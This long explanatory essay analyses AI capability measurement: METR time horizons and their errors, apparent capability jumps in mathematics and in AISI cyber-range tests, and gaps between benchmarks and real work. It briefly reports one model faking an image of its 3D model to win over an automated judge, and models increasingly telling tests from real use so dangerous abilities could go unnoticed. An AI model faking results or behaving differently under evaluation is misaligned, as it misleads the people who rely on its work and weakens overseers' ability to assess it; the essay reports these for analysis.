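|---|---|
| 29 seconds | 99% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
| 40 hours | 9% |

The same model therefore has a horizon of half a minute at a 99% success rate and eight hours at a 25% success rate. Neither figure is wrong, but a headline that gives a horizon without its success rate is incomplete.

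The 99% figure is also much less certain than the 50% one. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring it would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), which appeared a few months before GPT-5, explores a different curve by supposing that an agent runs the same risk of failure in every minute a task would take a human. If GPT-5 worked like that and had the same 50% horizon, its 80% horizon would be 44 minutes and its 99% horizon would be two minutes, four times as long as in the table.

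Even the 80% horizon is read off a fitted curve rather than measured separately. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so better results on long tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon (METR, 2026). Better results on short tasks can also lower the 50% horizon. In March 2026, METR (2026) took the results of Claude Opus 4.6, which occasionally failed very easy tasks, and changed every failure on tasks under 15 minutes into a success. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Failures on easy tasks force the curve to slope gently, which keeps the predicted success rate high on long tasks. Without those failures, the curve could fall more steeply.

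A 50% success rate can combine tasks the model always completes with tasks it always fails. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Somebody who knows which kinds of task suit the model can rely on it for those tasks much more than the average suggests.

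### From seven months to 3.6

METR plots each model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons. The slope gives the doubling time. METR's first estimate, reported in March 2025, was seven months, or growth of about 3.3 times a year.

Progress then sped up. By August 2025, ryan_greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Some later coverage has confused the old rate with the new one. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes a four-month doubling time to the original chart, but that is closer to the recent pace.

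| Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | about 4 minutes |
| o3 (April 2025) | 1 hour 32 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | about 12 hours |

By the last row, METR was running out of tasks that were hard enough. It had enlarged its suite in January 2026 from 170 tasks to 228, adding 73, removing 15 and revising 53. The change helped, but METR (2026) had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks it rated at eight hours or more, and had estimated the lengths of the other 26. Cotra (2026) reports a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, which revisits a forecast that already looked too low. METR needs many tasks that a model usually fails to locate the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and for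 Opus 4.6 it had few. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR responded to this problem in its update of 20 November by adding tasks that it expects to take people much longer, along with some open-ended ones that call for judgement, on which models do worse. The 3.6-month doubling time and the 27-hour horizon that Kinniment and colleagues reported come from the tasks with checkable answers. At that rate, horizons grow about tenfold a year. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) repeats a press description of the new horizon as about a working week, but 27 hours is closer to three and a half eight-hour days.

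The new figures are broadly consistent with the old chart. The increase from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes to 27 hours is about 3.6 doublings, and the update came at most 15.5 months after GPT-5's release. That is a doubling every 4.3 months at the slowest. The comparison is rough because the two horizons come from different tasks.

Timing people is still a problem with the harder tasks, and according to Faisal, most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. Having four people attempt each of fifty 27-hour tasks would take 5,400 hours, nearly three years of full-time work for one person. Kinniment and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty in their title, which describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure". The 27-hour figure therefore deserves less confidence than GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes, even though it comes from a newer suite.

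### Is every doubling the same size?

METR's formula assumes that doubling the human time always makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced the straight-line term with a flexible curve f:

P(success) = σ(a − b·f(log₂ t)).

The curve f can rise at varying rates, but it can never fall. It has the same shape for every AI system, so it converts human time into difficulty for AI. A fuller version of their model also gives each task its own difficulty and allows for similarities within families of tasks and between repeated attempts. The new estimates predicted results that the researchers had held back better than METR's method did.

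The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. A 30-minute task is only slightly harder for AI systems than a 2-minute one, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon was around 4 minutes and o3's was an hour and a half, so some of the rapid growth between them came from crossing a range where longer tasks were barely harder.

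This is a good reason to distrust the early part of the chart as a measure of ability, but a much weaker reason to distrust the recent part. GPT-5 and every later record-holder have horizons above 30 minutes, where multiplying task length by a given factor again adds roughly the same amount of difficulty. If the flat stretch had caused the acceleration, growth should have slowed once models left it, but it sped up. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but their data include too few tasks longer than a working day to show whether the line stays straight up to 27 hours.

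### How far off the horizons could be

METR treats the time a human needs for each task as exact, but people's times vary widely. In its March analysis, METR found that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. Many of the tasks with the longest recorded times probably have times that are too high by chance, which would inflate the horizons of the best models. METR roughly estimates that correcting for this would lower those horizons by about 30%, but it could not rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

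A different mistake, by contrast, makes horizons too short. METR averages only the successful attempts, which leaves out people who gave up or got the answer wrong, many of whom would have needed longer. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the failures included, and horizons rose by 28% to 47%. ErnestScribbler also tested a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people. This moved horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a reported 27 hours could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

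The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. This is not very surprising, because an error changes the slope of the trend line only if it grows or shrinks with task length. If METR's contractors all took twice as long as they should have, every task's length and every model's horizon would be twice too high, and the line would move up without getting steeper. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which the public data cannot test. Their quick times would make long tasks look shorter than they are, so progress would be even faster than the chart implies.

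The choice of tasks matters at least as much as the timing. METR considers it the main source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. When METR left out the 34 tasks that anyone can look up online, most models' horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks. METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is simply very good at the five RE-Bench problems, where the goal is to get the best possible performance from a piece of code or a model. If so, those five tasks, out of 228 in total, could account for most of the drop.

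METR has also corrected a mistake in its software, which until March 2026 included a penalty that made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Other reasonable choices of curve would lower them by up to 35%. Most of these changes stay inside the published confidence intervals, which are so wide that the exact horizon of any one model is unimportant.

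*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) reports that METR's first and second suites share 155 tasks and 1,707 runs, so similar results from the two are not independent confirmation. The change of suite in November is a better test because it introduced much longer tasks, but METR wrote or chose those too.

### What the errors do to a forecast

An error in the doubling time affects a forecast of AI in 2030 more than an error in today's horizon. A full-time working month is about 167 hours and a working year about 2,000. The table shows how long, counting from November 2026, models' horizon at a 50% success rate would take to reach each length. The starting horizon is first METR's 27 hours and then 12 hours, roughly the low end of ErnestScribbler's range.

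| Horizon now | Horizon to reach | If it doubles every 3.6 months | If it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 hours | A working month | 9.5 months | 18 months |
| 27 hours | A working year | 22 months | 43 months |
| 12 hours | A working month | 14 months | 27 months |
| 12 hours | A working year | 27 months | 52 months |

At the faster rate, cutting the starting horizon by more than half delays each milestone by about four months. Going back to the old doubling time delays the year-long task by 21 months, from the autumn of 2028 to the middle of 2030. Alarmed and sceptical people could agree on the 27-hour figure and still disagree about whether systems that can do year-long tasks will exist within the decade.

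Past data can't be used to tell which rate will hold. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* compares four reasonable statistical models of METR's earlier results, which fit the data about equally well but give sharply different forecasts. The later rows of the table also go far beyond what METR has tested. The suite it used for most of 2026 had no tasks over 30 hours, so a year-long horizon would be about 67 times the length of its longest task. That is about six doublings, and errors that hardly matter over one or two could become large over that range.

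### Common misreadings

The 27 hours in a 27-hour horizon refer to how long tasks take a person, not how long a model can work. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. An agent that runs for days does not necessarily have a long horizon either. METR gives the example of a thousand separate mathematics problems that take an hour each, which amount to a one-hour task done a thousand times because a thousand people could do them in parallel. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes another fault and the worker has to remember what has already failed.

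The horizon also doesn't measure the share of jobs that AI can do. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or freelancer with no prior knowledge of the project could do in two hours. An experienced colleague might finish the same work much faster. Few jobs consist of tasks that come with complete instructions and automatic scoring. METR rates its tasks on sixteen features that make real work messy, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the average score as 3.2, with no task above 8. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields but at very different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates far shorter horizons for real work inside OpenAI and Google.

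Some people also treat the chart as a gauge of danger. Nguyen and Fithian cite a comparison with the Keeling Curve, the record of rising carbon dioxide that alerted governments to climate change, and say METR's chart helped inspire calls for a slowdown in AI development. Ability on long tasks matters to the argument, since a system that can manage only a few minutes of work could hardly escape human control. But the chart measures whether a model can finish an assigned task, not what it would do unasked, what equipment it could reach or whether people could stop it.

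The success rate that matters also depends on the harm in question. A company that leaves an agent in charge of its accounts needs something like 99%, while a hacker may need to succeed only once. With GPT-5's 26% success rate on eight-hour tasks, five independent attempts would give a 78% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that fails a task once often fails it every time, so the true chance for a given target would usually be lower. But a hacker with many possible targets can switch to another when attempts on one fail.

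## What a sudden jump in ability shows

People tend to change their minds about AI when a single system does something that none had done before. Several such firsts came in late 2026. In September, OpenAI settled the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the mathematics of fluids that had been open for about 90 years. In November, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. On 1 December, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported that two OpenAI models had broken into a simulated company network that an older one had never entered. All three look like capability jumps, meaning rises in measured ability well above the earlier trend. How much a jump should change our expectations about AI depends on what caused it.

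### Where jumps come from

Some jumps are real breaks in the trend, in which models move to a higher level or start improving faster, and later models stay above the old trend line. The best-documented case is the break Epoch AI found when reasoning models arrived in late 2024. Epoch also notes that developers changed several things within the same few months, including how much reinforcement learning and inference compute they used, so the break may not have had a single cause. A break is hard to recognise in the week of a release because it takes later models to confirm it.

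Steady gains can also cross a threshold. A model may improve at an even pace for years before it can finish some long task. The new ability is real, but the underlying progress is no faster than before.

An all-or-nothing score can make gradual progress look sudden. If a grader gives no marks for a five-digit sum with one wrong digit, a model that gets four digits right scores the same as one that gets none right. When partial success has some value outside the test, the apparent jump isn't a real threshold. For example, a translation with one wrong word is still useful, so failing it hides progress. Strict scoring is right for proofs, however, because a proof with a gap in it is not a proof.

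Finally, the test, the tools or the amount of money a developer spent may have changed. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an article on a company blog, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on a security benchmark called ExploitBench, but 39% on a newer version that uses only software flaws from the previous three months. Anyone who compared an older model's score on the old version with GPT-6 Astra's on the new one could mistake progress for decline. Conversely, the same model with a hundred times the budget may look like a much better model.

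### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have argued for years about how many of these jumps come from the way tests are scored. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues, many of them at Google, published *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger models had it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' results. For example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on three-digit addition and similar sums until they reached about 13 billion parameters, and then did far better. The idea alarmed people who worry about AI safety, because a dangerous ability might appear in the same way.

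Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford University replied in 2023 with *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* In a large collection of tests, they found that over 92% of the apparent emergent abilities appeared under just two ways of scoring. One required the model's answer to match the correct text exactly, and the other gave credit on a multiple-choice question only if the model rated the right option highest. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many characters would need correcting, the jump became a gradual improvement. Adding more test questions had a similar effect even under the strict scoring, because it revealed that small models were occasionally right. They also deliberately created jumps in image-processing networks by choosing a strict enough score.

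This explained many jumps well, but it settled less than the title suggests. Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact matching could disguise gradual improvement. And people who ask for a sum usually want the exact answer. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a finer measure would have revealed steady progress, but a forecaster would have had to know in advance which measure to watch and at what score the ability would become useful.

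It is still unclear how well anyone can predict what future models will do. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), who wrote the second *International AI Safety Report* with guidance from more than 100 experts, think progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at its current pace, or accelerate dramatically. A shortage of data or energy could hold it back, and AI that speeds up AI research could accelerate it. They also report that models have become better at telling a test from real use, so developers could miss dangerous abilities before release. The public may then see what looks like a sudden jump, even though the model had the ability for some time.

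### Fifty steps in a row

Arithmetic shows how steady gains can cross a threshold. Suppose a task takes 50 steps in a row, one mistake ruins it, and each step has the same independent chance of success. The chance of finishing the task is then the chance of success per step raised to the 50th power.

| Reliability per step | Chance of finishing all 50 | Successes to expect in 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
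| 80% | 0.001% | 0 |
| 90% | 0.5% | 0.1 |
| 97% | 22% | 4 |
| 99% | 61% | 12 |
| 99.9% | 95% | 19 |

Going from 90% to 99% raises the chance of finishing more than a hundredfold. Going from 80% to 90% is a larger gain in percentage points, but a tester who made 20 attempts at each level would probably see no successes at either, and might report that the model had not improved.

One of AISI's earlier simulated networks, The Last Ones, is close to this example because an attack on it takes 32 steps. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, one version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and a newer version in 6 of 10. If all the steps were equally hard and independent, reliability per step would have risen from 96.3% to 98.4%, so a gain of about two percentage points could double the success rate. But ten attempts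 per version is a very small sample. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still get six or more of the nine successes about 18% of the time.

Gradual improvement can still lead to sudden harm, because the damage usually depends on whether the task gets finished. A network break-in does a company the same harm even if the intruder's reliability at each step had been rising steadily for two years.

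It also does not make the result easy to predict. A forecaster who expects 98% reliability per step in the 50-step task predicts a 36% success rate, but if reliability turns out to be 99%, the true rate is 61%. Recovering from mistakes also matters a great deal. Bengio and colleagues list recovery from basic errors in long tasks among the things that models still did badly at the start of 2026. If a model is 97% reliable per step and learns to notice and repair half of its mistakes, its effective reliability rises to 98.5% and its chance of finishing rises from 22% to 47%, although it makes as many mistakes as before. Some steps in real tasks are also much harder than others. If a model cannot do one of them at all, its success rate stays at zero however good it gets at the other 49, then jumps when it learns that step.

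### Three mathematical results

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each, is whether a flow that starts out smooth can reach a point where its speed grows without limit. OpenAI's agents proved that this can happen, and the proof passed a check in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step of an argument. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) credits a new internal model, more capable than GPT-6 Astra, with a "step change in performance". The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once and succeeded about 88 hours after the first agents started. Work on the problem used about 130 billion output tokens. OpenAI told reporters that the cost was in the millions of dollars, according to Axios' *OpenAI's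 historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

The model and the spending therefore both changed at once. If all 10,000 agents had worked for the full 88 hours, they would have used 880,000 agent-hours, equal to 440 years of full-time work for one person. To separate the two causes, OpenAI could give GPT-6 Astra the same budget or give the new model a small one. There is already a hint that the model mattered. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to settle a related open problem about fluids without viscosity, a major result in its own right that used less than 1% as many agent-hours.

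The step may also have been smaller than it looked from outside. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, recounts that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had spent almost a year on related problems. They used AI extensively, including OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol, and had a breakthrough on 15 August. OpenAI began its own effort after hearing a rumour that turned out to be about Buckmaster and Alpöge's work. Experts using older models had therefore already made some of the progress, although on a different version of the problem.

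In October OpenAI's models also proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI announced the proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. A second major theorem so soon after Navier–Stokes makes it hard to attribute the first to luck or to an unusually suitable problem. It is weaker evidence about work outside mathematics, because a computer could check this proof too.

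The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeta function, whose zeros (the places where it equals zero) help mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. It states that all the zeros, apart from some that are easy to account for, lie on a single line. In August 2026 an unreleased version of Claude tried and failed to prove this. It raised the share of zeros proven to lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). Even a share of 100% would not prove the hypothesis, because rare exceptions could still exist. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* judged that the main problem was no closer to a solution.

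Just over three months later it was solved. On 20 November Alpöge released a proof in 17 million lines of Lean code, and the next day independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof-checking programs. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes how few people had expected this. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year. A partial measure of progress existed and was rising quickly, but it gave no useful warning, since progress on a proof can stay invisible until somebody finds the missing idea.

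It is unclear how much of the change between August and November came from a better model, how much from more computation and how much from Alpöge. Alessandro Maria Masullo also wrote a rival proof without AI, a 900-page draft that mathematicians were still checking in late November. If it is correct, a human solved the problem at about the same time, and the AI result would be weaker evidence that AI had surpassed the best mathematicians. It would still show that AI had caught up with them on one of their hardest problems.

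Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for many years, called the Riemann hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". A canary warns miners because the gas that kills it also kills people. The comparison therefore depends on whether the ability to prove theorems comes with the abilities that would make an AI system dangerous, such as planning in a changing world or deceiving the people in charge of it. Williams leaves this open and suggests that AI might solve the hardest mathematical problems while struggling to plan a wedding. Williams adds that the proof may be more informative about AI research itself, which mathematical ability could speed up because improving AI models involves a good deal of mathematical optimisation.

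There is some direct evidence that the gains were uneven. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge tried to write a version people could read, but it ran past 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians have to find correct proofs and explain them clearly, but only the first task has an automatic checker.

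### The network that GPT-5.6 Sol never entered

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, a simulated network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, it contained no deliberate weak route for models to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while the two Astra models succeeded in every completed run. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) puts the number of completed runs at 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The head of AISI wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

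A model that succeeds 78% of the time would still get twelve successes out of twelve about one time in twenty, so that result does not prove that a model always succeeds. But the gap between the old model and the new ones is far too large to be chance, unless AISI made only a few attempts with the old one.

The all-or-nothing score accounts for part of the gap. A run counted as a success only if the model reached one particular goal, so GPT-5.6 Sol would have scored zero whether it got nowhere or got most of the way. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, compares two of the same models on a wider range of tasks:

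| Irregular's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | none solved | none solved |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |

On most of these tests the success rate roughly doubled, which is a large improvement between successive models but far smaller than a rise from never succeeding to always succeeding. Zero Energy seems to have been just too hard for the old model, while the new ones could handle it comfortably. The elite tasks were harder still.

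A real acceleration in hacking ability probably also contributed. AISI tracks the length of security task that models can complete, much as METR does for software. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI put the doubling time at 8 months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026, and that newer models then beat even the second estimate. However, those estimates limited each model to 2.5 million tokens. A median run of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy used 73.1 million, 29 times as many, so the two sets of results are not comparable. The median run cost $168, so money was hardly an obstacle.

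The conditions of the test limit what it implies about real companies. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists the main ones. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. The network had automatic protection but no people or AI systems responding to the intrusion, and one of the standard Windows defences was off for technical reasons. The network was small and had no real users. A setup error also gave the models a better starting position than intended. If these conditions were the same for all three models, they cannot explain why one failed and the others succeeded, but they could explain why the success rate was 100% rather than, say, 40%. Some of AISI's other caveats suggest that the test may have understated the models' ability, since a larger budget or a human guide might have improved the results.

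This jump probably carries over to some other abilities. AISI regards skill at cyberattacks as largely a by-product of general gains in programming and autonomy, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. If so, a model that can break into a hardened network should also be better at other long computer tasks, including harmless ones. But the improvement did not extend to everything. noze points out that when models could use tools, GPT-6 Astra came last among those compared on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions.

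### How far to update on a jump

Bayes' rule is the standard method for working out how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. Suppose an observer gives a 30% chance that the trend in AI has sped up. A model then makes a jump. The observer thinks a jump had a probability of 0.6 if the trend has sped up and 0.3 if it has not, since thresholds, strict scores and bigger budgets can all produce jumps on an unchanged trend. The new probability is

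(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.3) = 0.18 / 0.39, or about 46%.

The observer should think a faster trend much more likely than before, but still slightly less likely than not.

This calculation assumes that the observer picked the model before knowing the result, which is rarely how news works. Suppose six developers each release a model, with the same probabilities as before and independent results, and the observer hears only that at least one reported a jump. The chance of this is 1 − 0.4⁶, or 99.6%, if the trend has sped up, and 1 − 0.7⁶, or 88%, if it has not. Because the news was likely either way, it raises the probability that the trend has sped up only from 30% to about 33%.

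| What the observer learns | Probability that the trend has sped up |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 30% |
| One developer, chosen in advance, had a jump | 46% |
| At least one of six had a jump | 33% |
| Exactly one of six had a jump | 5% |
| Exactly four of six had a jump | 69% |

If five of the six developers had no jump, that is strong evidence against a general acceleration. But the five ordinary releases would attract little attention, and a reader who saw only the headline about the sixth would wrongly conclude that a general acceleration had become more likely.

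Selective reporting weakens evidence much less when the event would have been very surprising anyway. OpenAI tried all six of the open Millennium problems before it concentrated on Navier–Stokes, so a sceptic can fairly object that it had six chances. Suppose each problem had a 1% chance of being solved if the trend had not sped up and a 10% chance if it had. A success on one problem named in advance would raise the observer's probability that the trend had sped up from 30% to 81%. At least one success in six would raise it to 77%. The objection is therefore weak against a solution to a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for 90 years, though it would be strong against a slightly better score on one benchmark out of dozens.

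Another error is to count related results as separate evidence. Two companies that use similar methods resolved Navier–Stokes, local smoothing and the Riemann hypothesis within three months. If one improvement in mathematical ability explains all three results, the second and third add much less evidence than the first did.

A complete record avoids most of these problems. The mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues tried an AI system called AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, and Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) gives the full results. AlphaEvolve improved slightly on the best known solution in 23 cases, equalled it in 36 and fell short in the other eight. Someone who read only about the 23 improvements would have thought AlphaEvolve far more reliable at beating human work than it was. Williams says that OpenAI released 706 significant mathematical results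 at once in October, but we can't calculate a success rate without knowing how many problems the models attempted.

Sceptics who collect embarrassing failures make the same mistake in reverse. Suppose 100,000 people try to trick a chatbot with an easy question. A chatbot that fails once in a hundred tries will produce about 1,000 failures, and one that fails once in ten thousand will produce about ten. Either would supply enough screenshots for an entertaining article, so readers couldn't tell from the article which chatbot was a hundred times more reliable. A failure shows that the model can still go wrong in that way, which matters in jobs where a single mistake is serious. But measuring how often it goes wrong takes a systematic test, such as the Apple study with the undersized kiwis.

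## What the benchmarks leave out: judgement, reliability and real work

A systematic test can also mislead if it covers only work that is easy to mark, as METR's time-horizon suite does. In May 2025, the best models could do hour-long tasks about half the time, and Ho (2025) asked in *Where's my ten minute AGI?* why AI had not taken over more everyday work. Most emails take less than an hour to write, yet billions of people still spent part of their day on them.

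### Why the best-measured skills are also the best-trained

Reinforcement learning needs many attempts and a grade for each one. If a computer can test a piece of code in one minute, a thousand computers can grade 1.44 million attempts a day. But if it takes six months to find out whether a research direction was any good, a thousand teams working in parallel would produce only 2,000 grades a year. Many of those grades would also be wrong, because a good idea can fail through bad luck.

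Benchmark designers face the same constraint. METR runs each model at least six times on each of 228 tasks, or at least 1,368 attempts in total. If a person spent an hour on each attempt, marking one model would take about eight months of full-time work. A program can do the marking for almost nothing, so benchmarks consist largely of tasks that a program can mark, which are also the cheapest to train on. Benchmark scores can therefore rise faster than ability at other work. Naam calls this a selection bias and credits METR with trying to correct it.

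AI agents often score lower when people mark their work than when automatic tests do. When METR judged agents' work as a whole instead of by automatic tests, their performance dropped substantially. In March 2026, METR also reported that many code changes that pass the automatic tests in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real programming problems, would not be good enough for the software's maintainers to accept.

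A language model could grade the work instead, which would make untidy work almost as easy to grade as code. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an attempt to build an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of commissioned freelance jobs such as floor plans and 3D models. Human judges had accepted 3.3% of the work of four earlier AI systems, and the researchers adjusted the automated judge to match that rate. The automated judge then badly overrated two newer models. On one job, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of its 3D model. Reinforcement learning with a judge like this would reward work that only looks finished.

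### Four limits, and how to test them

"AI can't do real work" is too vague for any result to refute. Four narrower claims are testable:

- Models have poor judgement when feedback is slow. A tester could ask models and experts to rank the same research proposals, then compare the rankings with how the projects turned out.
- Models are unreliable over long work. A tester could run the same long tasks many times and compare the 80% horizon with the 50% one. In METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the 80% horizon was about a fifth as long.
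- Models do not learn on the job. Using a model does not normally change its parameters, so an agent has to rely on notes and on whatever it can reread. A tester could give an agent and a new employee fifty tasks in the same unfamiliar software, and see whose results improve more between the first task and the last.
- Models cope badly with messy or underspecified tasks. A tester could compare tasks that take people equally long but differ in how messy they are.

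METR made the last comparison in its original paper, using the sixteen features of messy work. On the HCAST tasks, each additional feature lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points from what the task's length would predict. Messiness accounted for only about a quarter of the differences in success rate that length left unexplained.

### METR's tests of judgement

In one of the judgement tasks that Kinniment and colleagues used in November, models designed new evaluations of AI systems and METR's researchers scored the designs. This tests judgement well because a program cannot tell whether an evaluation would teach researchers anything, while METR's staff are well placed to judge because designing evaluations is their job. In another judgement task, models scored philosophical arguments.

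The models did worse than people at scoring the arguments. The result on evaluation design is less clear. According to Newsroom America, which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR's employees considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. But the same article says that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reach "borderline above the bar" on this task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. These statements conflict if the bar is usefulness, but not if it is a minimum standard of competence, because a competent design may still not be worth using.

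On the first reading, models improved considerably in a year but had not yet designed an evaluation that METR wanted. That is fairly good evidence that judgement lagged behind programming, but weak evidence for a permanent limit. The result is also much less precise than a coding score, because experts have time to read only a limited number of designs and may disagree about them. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tests and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work. He said a fuller understanding would take much more research.

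OpenAI's researchers describe a similar weakness. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) summarises interviews in which they criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop". Asked about a sample of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they said people had come up with them, but they also said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights about pretraining for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas. Memories of who thought of something are not very reliable, but the change between the two models is hard to reconcile with the view that agents contribute only labour.

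### How OpenAI's agents do on real tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, measures how well agents do the work that the company's own researchers give them.

| Time a person would need | Finished without help, March 2026 | Finished without help, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

A success here means the agent completed the task without human intervention. The figures are less exact than benchmark scores. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) notes that OpenAI estimated the success rates and that the time bands come from estimates of human effort.

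Researchers do not choose tasks for agents at random, and their choices changed over the period. Suppose an agent consistently succeeds at 60% of routine tasks and 10% of unusual ones. If 26% of the tasks researchers delegate are routine, its overall success rate is 23%. If they learn what the agent is good at and raise the routine share to 72%, the rate rises to 46%, although the agent is no better than before. OpenAI's agents did improve over those seven months, but we can't tell from the published rates how much of the gain came from better models and how much from better delegation.

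The bias could also run the other way. By October, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once at their daily peak, on average, according to The Rundown AI. A person with several agents running loses little when one fails, so it makes sense to give them some tasks they are unlikely to complete. That would lower the success rate even as the agents became more useful.

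Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. OpenAI estimated a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. A computer can usually test whether code works, so the second figure suggests that agents can often fail even at work that is easy to check. The serving code has to fit into a large existing system, and an agent may lack knowledge that OpenAI's engineers have built up over years.

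### Naam's thirty-threefold gap

OpenAI acknowledges that its models do worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original suite. Naam estimated that, at an 80% success rate, benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as those for real work inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those for real work inside Google. METR had not measured all the models involved, so he used horizons extrapolated from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

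Naam's second comparison produces much larger ratios. For the strongest model available on 1 September, the extrapolation gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times his figure for real work at OpenAI and 177 times his figure for Google. His real-work horizons are therefore about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

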